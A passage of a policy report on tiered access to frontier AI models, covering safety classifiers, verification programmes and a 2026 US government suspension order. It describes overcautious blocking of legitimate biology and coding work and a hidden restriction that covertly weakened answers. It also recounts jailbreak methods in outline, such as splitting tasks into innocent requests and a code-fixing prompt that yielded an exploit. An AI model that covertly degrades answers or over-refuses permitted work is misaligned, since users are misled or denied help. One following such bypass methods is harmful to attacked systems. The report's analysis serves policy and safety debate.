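The fallback model must be weak in the field it handles, so Anthropic cannot simply use its latest model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 was already available. A user whose work often triggers the classifiers therefore falls further behind other users with each new release.

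People also try to get round classifiers. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that they can be detected before people use them widely.

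An attacker can split a job into requests that look innocent separately. Anthropic needs records to detect this, so it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that regulated industries need to opt out of data retention, as they could with earlier models.

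Anthropic responded with a system that runs automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own storage. In November it was still testing this system with selected companies, and in the meantime it exempted eligible customers from retention. All other customers still had to accept 30-day retention.

### Why nearly all flags are false alarms

Malicious users are rare, so most flags are wrong even if the classifiers are good. Suppose a model handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifiers flag 5 per cent, or 50,000. Even if they catch all 100 malicious sessions, only 0.2 per cent of the flags are correct. The other 49,900 interrupt harmless users.

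Let *m* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the classifiers catch, and *f* the share of all sessions that they flag. The share of flags that are correct is *rm*/*f*. Here *m* is 0.0001 and *f* is 0.05, so this share cannot exceed 0.002 even when *r* is 1. To exceed that limit, the developer has to flag fewer harmless sessions.

The number of malicious sessions in the example is invented, but the 5 per cent is close to a real figure. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. If real attackers are nearly as rare as in the example, one flag does not justify closing an account. Giving a weaker answer is more proportionate, because it inconveniences most harmless users only slightly.

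A second check reduces false alarms. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Opus 5 has a simple probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output. If a second check cleared 90 per cent of the harmless sessions among the 50,000 and kept 95 of the 100 malicious ones, 5,085 flags would remain, of which 1.9 per cent would be correct. That share is about nine times higher than without the second check, but there would still be more than 50 false alarms for each correct flag.

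Verification exempts people whose work often triggers the classifiers. Suppose 30,000 of the original false alarms came from security professionals, and the developer verifies these users and lifts their restrictions. The number of flags falls to 20,000, but the maximum share that could be correct rises only from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, so a flag on anyone else is still almost certainly wrong. The professionals benefit most, because they can now use the full model in 30,000 more sessions.

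The danger is that some attackers will pass the check or steal a verified account. If five of the 100 malicious sessions get through this way, the developer has allowed five dangerous sessions in return for 30,000 useful ones, or one for every 6,000. That is worthwhile unless the extra harm an attacker can do in one session with the full model is more than 6,000 times the extra good a professional does in one, which it might well be if the attack is on a hospital network.

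The checks also take money and time. If the 30,000 sessions belong to 3,000 people and each check costs $50, the developer spends $150,000, or $5 a session. The cost per session falls as those people continue to use the model. Each applicant also has to prepare evidence and wait for a decision.

In the example, every interruption of a harmless user by the classifiers counts as a false alarm, but Anthropic's definition is narrower. Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use requests, so it does not count a fallback triggered by a virologist's own vaccine research as a false alarm. Its figures on improvement can therefore leave out the burden on professionals. They can also reflect a change in the rules. Anthropic reported about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the fall to the company's decision to let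 people search for flaws.

### What users have to prove

OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. In May OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels:

- Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. They can use it to judge how serious a reported flaw is, analyse malicious software, write rules that detect attacks, and test repairs.
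- A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with penetration testing and red teaming, in which staff play the part of an attacker.

OpenAI illustrates the differences in permissions with two requests. In the first, a user wants a working demonstration of a published software flaw to check a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for affected versions of the software. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and tries it on a practice server. In the second, the user wants to test a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the test. The website owner's consent matters most at that point, and OpenAI cannot tell from the request whether the owner has given it.

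The third level differs mainly in what users are permitted to do. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Even verified users of GPT-5.5 may not use it to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or break into other people's systems.

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security work and the tasks they plan. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access to customers. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to switch on stronger account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff used phishing-resistant logins. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security industry, which probably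 favours large firms.

Anthropic's equivalent began in April with a single level for its Opus models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the conditions:

| Tier | Work it permits | What applicants must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Identity, a description of the security work, and basic account security | No default limit for organisations; individuals may also apply | Two days |
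| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and building exploits for it | Also evidence of an established testing team, background checks and company-controlled devices | Up to 75, organisations only | Two weeks, though high demand makes it longer |
| Specialized | The same work on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Also authority to test such systems, and what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing | Up to 25, organisations only | None; the US government takes part in the review |

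Some rules apply to every tier. Nobody may use the models for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. An organisation may use its access only on its own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services whose customers can't prompt the model or see its raw output, but doesn't yet accept them for services that allow either.

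An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. These conditions are reasonable, but they measure how established an applicant is, which is only a rough guide to honesty. They also do little to show whether the owner has permitted a test. Anthropic relies on in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

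Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the Specialized tier, so they did not lose their position when it opened the programme to others.

Developers of downloadable models cannot run tiers like these. The nearest equivalent is the safety review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3.

### Biology programmes

The line between safe and dangerous tasks is harder to draw in biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the microbe the vaccine is meant to stop. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic gives both examples and acknowledges that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

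At first, the control was close to a flat refusal for biologists. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable would send questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, had told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to send fewer harmless requests to the older model over time.

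On 7 August Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. It rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Fable 5 could then explain a patient's laboratory results or help a doctor with clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

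Professionals missed out on substantial benefits while they waited. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 different targets, and outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical success rate of 10 to 15 per cent.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to close this gap. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by the time it released version 5.1, and by November life-sciences researchers in general could apply. Participants remain subject to the cybersecurity safeguards, just as verified security staff remain subject to the biology safeguards. One of the clearest advantages of tiers over a yes-or-no decision is that a virologist and a penetration tester can each get the help they need without either getting all of the model's dangerous abilities.

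Tiers restrain only those who use the model as customers. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

### The hidden limit on building rival models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also restricted help with building rival frontier models (the most advanced AI systems), because it worried that Fable would help other developers build powerful systems faster without adequate safeguards. Unlike the other restrictions, this one was invisible to users. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. According to Fortune (2026), the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

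The plan appeared on page 13 of the system card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert described the visible filters for hacking and biology as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views.

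His distinction is a good one. Users who see a fallback can rephrase the request or go to another company. If the restriction is hidden, a scientist who gets poor advice about training a model can't tell whether the idea was bad or Fable's answer was deliberately weakened. Secrecy makes a restriction harder to evade, because people don't learn which requests trigger it. But it also damages trust in answers unrelated to rival models, since users can't be sure which answers Anthropic has weakened.

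Anthropic soon apologised and made the limit visible. Flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other fields, and the API gave a reason for refusing. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction. According to the revised system card, the restriction covers only a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models.

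The hidden limit therefore no longer applies to Fable 5. It is less clear whether the visible one carried over to version 5.2, since Help Net Security describes fallbacks only for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also restricted AI research during 5.2's training by keeping skills such as improving the design of language models roughly at the level of Opus 5.5. It also strengthened its protections against distillation.

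A limit made in training applies to all users alike. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so no verification programme can give a customer a skill that the model didn't learn. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the model partly to stay below the threshold in its own safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of research. His evidence is that METR tested an earlier version that was better at such research than the released one. That would also fit Anthropic's stated aim of not speeding up AI development.

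### Flaws found, and who was left out

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws before Glasswing's public launch. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

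These totals do not show how many of the flaws an ordinary public model would have found. For a fairer comparison, Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 per cent. The difference of about 150 flaws is a useful gain, but it does not make Mythos 5.2 a different class of tool. The difference may have been larger in April. Epoch AI compared results on about fifteen security tests and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits.

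Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

Restricting a model helps defenders only while attackers lack an equivalent. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Chrome test, and its weights were public by 28 August. On that one measure, the head start lasted less than five months.

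#### Blocked work

Because Fable and Mythos share a model, the difference between their scores directly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. The safeguards can therefore worsen results for users doing ordinary programming, even though Opus 4.8 takes over the tasks that the classifiers flag. On a test of scientific research, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 was only 0.7 points.

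When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in July, after the US government had forced the company to withdraw it, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Version 5.2 reduced this problem, with about 55 per cent fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

Verification solves the problem quickly for some people. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a security researcher's work one morning and Anthropic verified the researcher that afternoon. The researcher was an early applicant to the single-level programme, and one case is weak evidence of how long a small testing firm now waits for the Red Team tier.

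#### Unauthorised users

Crypto Valley Journal also mentions unauthorised access to Mythos through a third party's systems, but gives no details of who got in or what they did. Vetting an organisation does not cover its contractors or everyone who can access its accounts.

#### Small and foreign users

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 partners, because a single fix by a large software company protects all its users. But it leaves out hospitals and small businesses that have to defend their own networks.

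*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks as saying that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". Anthropic largely agrees, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers would probably need the most advanced tools. The first 200 organisations were at most 0.2 per cent of that number.

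A company that chooses its customers can also decide which of their competitors fall behind. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's published criteria make its choices easier to predict than its April invitations did. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that it judges to violate its policies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run large projects of this kind.

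Smaller users have more options than they had in April. An independent researcher with a paid account can apply for the Defense tier, and an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

Access has been less certain for foreign users. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access. But when Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it at first, while the company worked with the US government on admitting others.

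## Government orders on who may use a model, 2026

Anthropic had to settle foreign access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government because officials had begun deciding who could use the most capable American models. They started in June 2026 with a voluntary review scheme. Ten days later, they issued an order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline worldwide.

### From voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

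On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

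Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The government would see a model first, then the partners, then the public, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Press reports often describe this simply as a review before public release.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, one worry about that draft was that voluntary review could become licensing. Under a clause in the signed version, nothing in the section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence.

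On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with stronger and weaker safeguards. In a letter the company received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it not to give either to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

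Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check nationality in that time. An internet address suggests where a customer is, but the order applied by nationality, so it covered a French student in Chicago but not an American in Paris. On a service with 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, even a check that caught 99.9 per cent of the foreign nationals would admit 50,000 of them. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening.

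Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and institutions use it, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). His letter exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains, so approved companies did not have to separate their staff by nationality. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable stayed offline, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

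On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. The company had planned an open launch and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. It called the preview a temporary step and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

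Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

### The export-control power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify one company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

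It is doubtful that the power covers a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question. The order relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad. But the regulations require a "release" of the technology, which normally means someone receives its source code or something similar. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the weights. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

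The government could reply that users can train a rival model on a model's answers, so that access amounts to a slow release. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though people can, with enough effort, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might count as such information. That would support a control on those answers, but Lutnick's letter covered both models in full.

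The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

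The regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. A developer that had posted its weights for anyone to download would have a stronger claim to this exemption than one that kept them on its own servers. Export law had similarly favoured full publication of the flu papers over restricted sharing.

### Whether the danger justified the order

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

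David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official as saying that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...".

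Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested at least eight weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security specialist and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models already pose.

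More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders".

The published evidence supports the critics, although much of it comes from Anthropic and the government has not released its own. The order was also poorly suited to the danger Sacks described. If a simple trick turned Fable into a weapon, American criminals could use it as easily as foreign ones, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic might be best able to fix the flaw. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models.

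Anthropic ended the dispute partly by adding a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

The two sides had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The measure would score a jailbreak method on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's results are right. A shared scale alone would not have settled the argument on 12 June, since somebody still had to run the tests before the order took effect.

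### An unpublished list and an unpublished framework

Little is known about how officials choose trusted partners. Anthropic described those approved on 26 June as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* reports that many of them already belonged to Project Glasswing. It also quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, as saying that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

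The June order states the partnerships' purpose only in general terms, as promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Glasswing had left out many such users, but nobody outside the programme can tell how many have since gained access.

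The administration finished the review framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials were still refusing to disclose it in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that the large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. A small developer therefore cannot easily tell whether its next model needs a review, while its biggest competitors can plan for one.

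Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it. But officials can publish the threshold and keep the test secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules did this for decades. They gave the encryption key length above which a company needed permission, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could publish a similar threshold for AI models, based on computing power or measured ability.

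### The case that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the result is effectively a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

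Conner had set out the argument more fully in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's account, the administration sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access, and determines when the public can use it. No law requires developers to take part, but they all saw what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

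People with different politics, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026), also called the arrangement an involuntary system of approval.

The June shutdown did not contradict the wording of the executive order's promise not to create licensing, though Conner considers it a stark contradiction. The clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another section preserves every power agencies have under existing law, including the one Commerce used. The clause therefore gave developers much less protection than it appeared to.

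His description of the effect is still fair. In one respect the arrangement is harder on developers than an ordinary licence, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Conner also points out that an administration could abuse the arrangement by secretly naming one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, or by holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's.

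In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, coordinate with officials on future releases, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

### Proposals for a law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

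Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main sanction is the power to block. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the most graduated of the three because those limits place a condition on development, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

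None of these powers would, by itself, give a regulator a moderate response to a moderate problem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a review agency with four:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would repair the flaw and monitor use.
- If the model moderately increased the danger of misuse, the developer would narrow access and keep fuller records.
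- If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency would impose temporary restrictions and require repairs.
- For an acute threat to national security, it would issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

A repair would have been enough if Anthropic's account of June is right, but the government needed at least temporary restrictions if Sacks's is. So the choice of remedy depends on who establishes the facts and how quickly. Rasser would give the agency 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to issue a written finding. The agency should be able to check within 72 hours whether other models can write the same exploit, especially if it already has test results from a pre-release review.

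Rasser also wants a 30-day review before every release of a frontier model. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed ones in early December. If the open-weight model's developers kept to their schedule, delaying American models by a month would cut the closed models' lead by about a third. The lead would shrink less if the review ran alongside developers' existing tests, as Rasser expects it to.

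The Atlantic Council is more concerned with limiting emergency power. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Lutnick's order would probably have failed the requirement to find broad, ongoing harm, since nobody had shown that the jailbreak had harmed anyone.

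Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing system for publishing weights should include the safeguards for speech, even though it is unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech.

### Tiers run by regulators

Congress has mostly considered whether a model may be released. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to decide who may use it as well. They propose three tiers:

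| Tier | Models | Who may use them | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registered users, with stricter checks on stronger models | Open or gated |
| Frontier | The most capable | Vetted organisations, for approved purposes and with full records | Not downloadable |

A regulator would judge each system on its capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The strictest result would decide the system's tier. A moderately capable model that can run unsupervised for long periods would therefore tend towards the frontier tier, because one mistake or misuse could do more damage.

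The strictest-result rule is cautious but can produce odd classifications. A small open model suits the learning tier when a school uses it. If an airline used the same model in its operations, the system would move to the frontier tier, where weights should not be downloadable, even though anyone could already download them.

The scheme is also less finely graduated than what Anthropic already does. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so taken literally, the rule would put both in the frontier tier and take Fable away from the general public, including people who use it for harmless work. Regulators could avoid this by classifying permitted abilities instead of whole models.

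#### The European rules on open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts developers that publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and other companies, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

That relief does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that level, and a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

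The European rules are therefore graded by how powerful a model is, with one main threshold, and they define fairly sharply what counts as open. A gated download gets no relief for being partly open, because its weights are not public. The Act also doesn't set tiers of users for general-purpose models. It regulates what developers must do and lets them decide which customers get which abilities.

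### Who should set the tiers

Developers know their models best and can change a rule without waiting for a new law, but they also profit from access. A government can bind every developer within its borders and use intelligence that companies lack. In June, however, the American government imposed the widest restriction available, based on evidence it did not publish, after a competitor of Anthropic complained.

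Toh and Jain recommend an independent body, which would have less reason to favour either side. They compare it to the group that publishes the internet's technical standards, and want it to publish the criteria and required evidence for each tier. Such a body cannot punish a developer that ignores it unless a government gives it the power to do so.

In the best arrangement, an independent evaluator would test models against published criteria, a government agency would restrict access only on the evaluator's written finding, and courts could review the agency's decision. Developers would check customers and manage the access tiers from day to day. The Atlantic Council proposes a similar arrangement, with CAISI as the evaluator and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as the enforcer.

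CAISI is not yet fit for that role. It has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, according to Rasser. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order, can dismiss its leaders at will. Developers and foreign governments will have little reason to trust its findings over the Secretary's until its leaders have fixed terms and its funding is protected.

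Developers may also hide problems from an evaluator whose findings can lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council suggests that the trigger for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. Public thresholds would help here too, because an agency could then require a test of every model above them, even if its developer had reported nothing.

Private auditors offer a weaker form of independence, because an auditor that a company hires can find faults but cannot decide who may use the model. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord promising to have outsiders check their safety controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external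 auditor* (2026).

No national body could apply such tiers to weights that are already public. During the June shutdown, foreign users who lost access to Fable could turn to Kimi K2.7, which could write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's tests. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.
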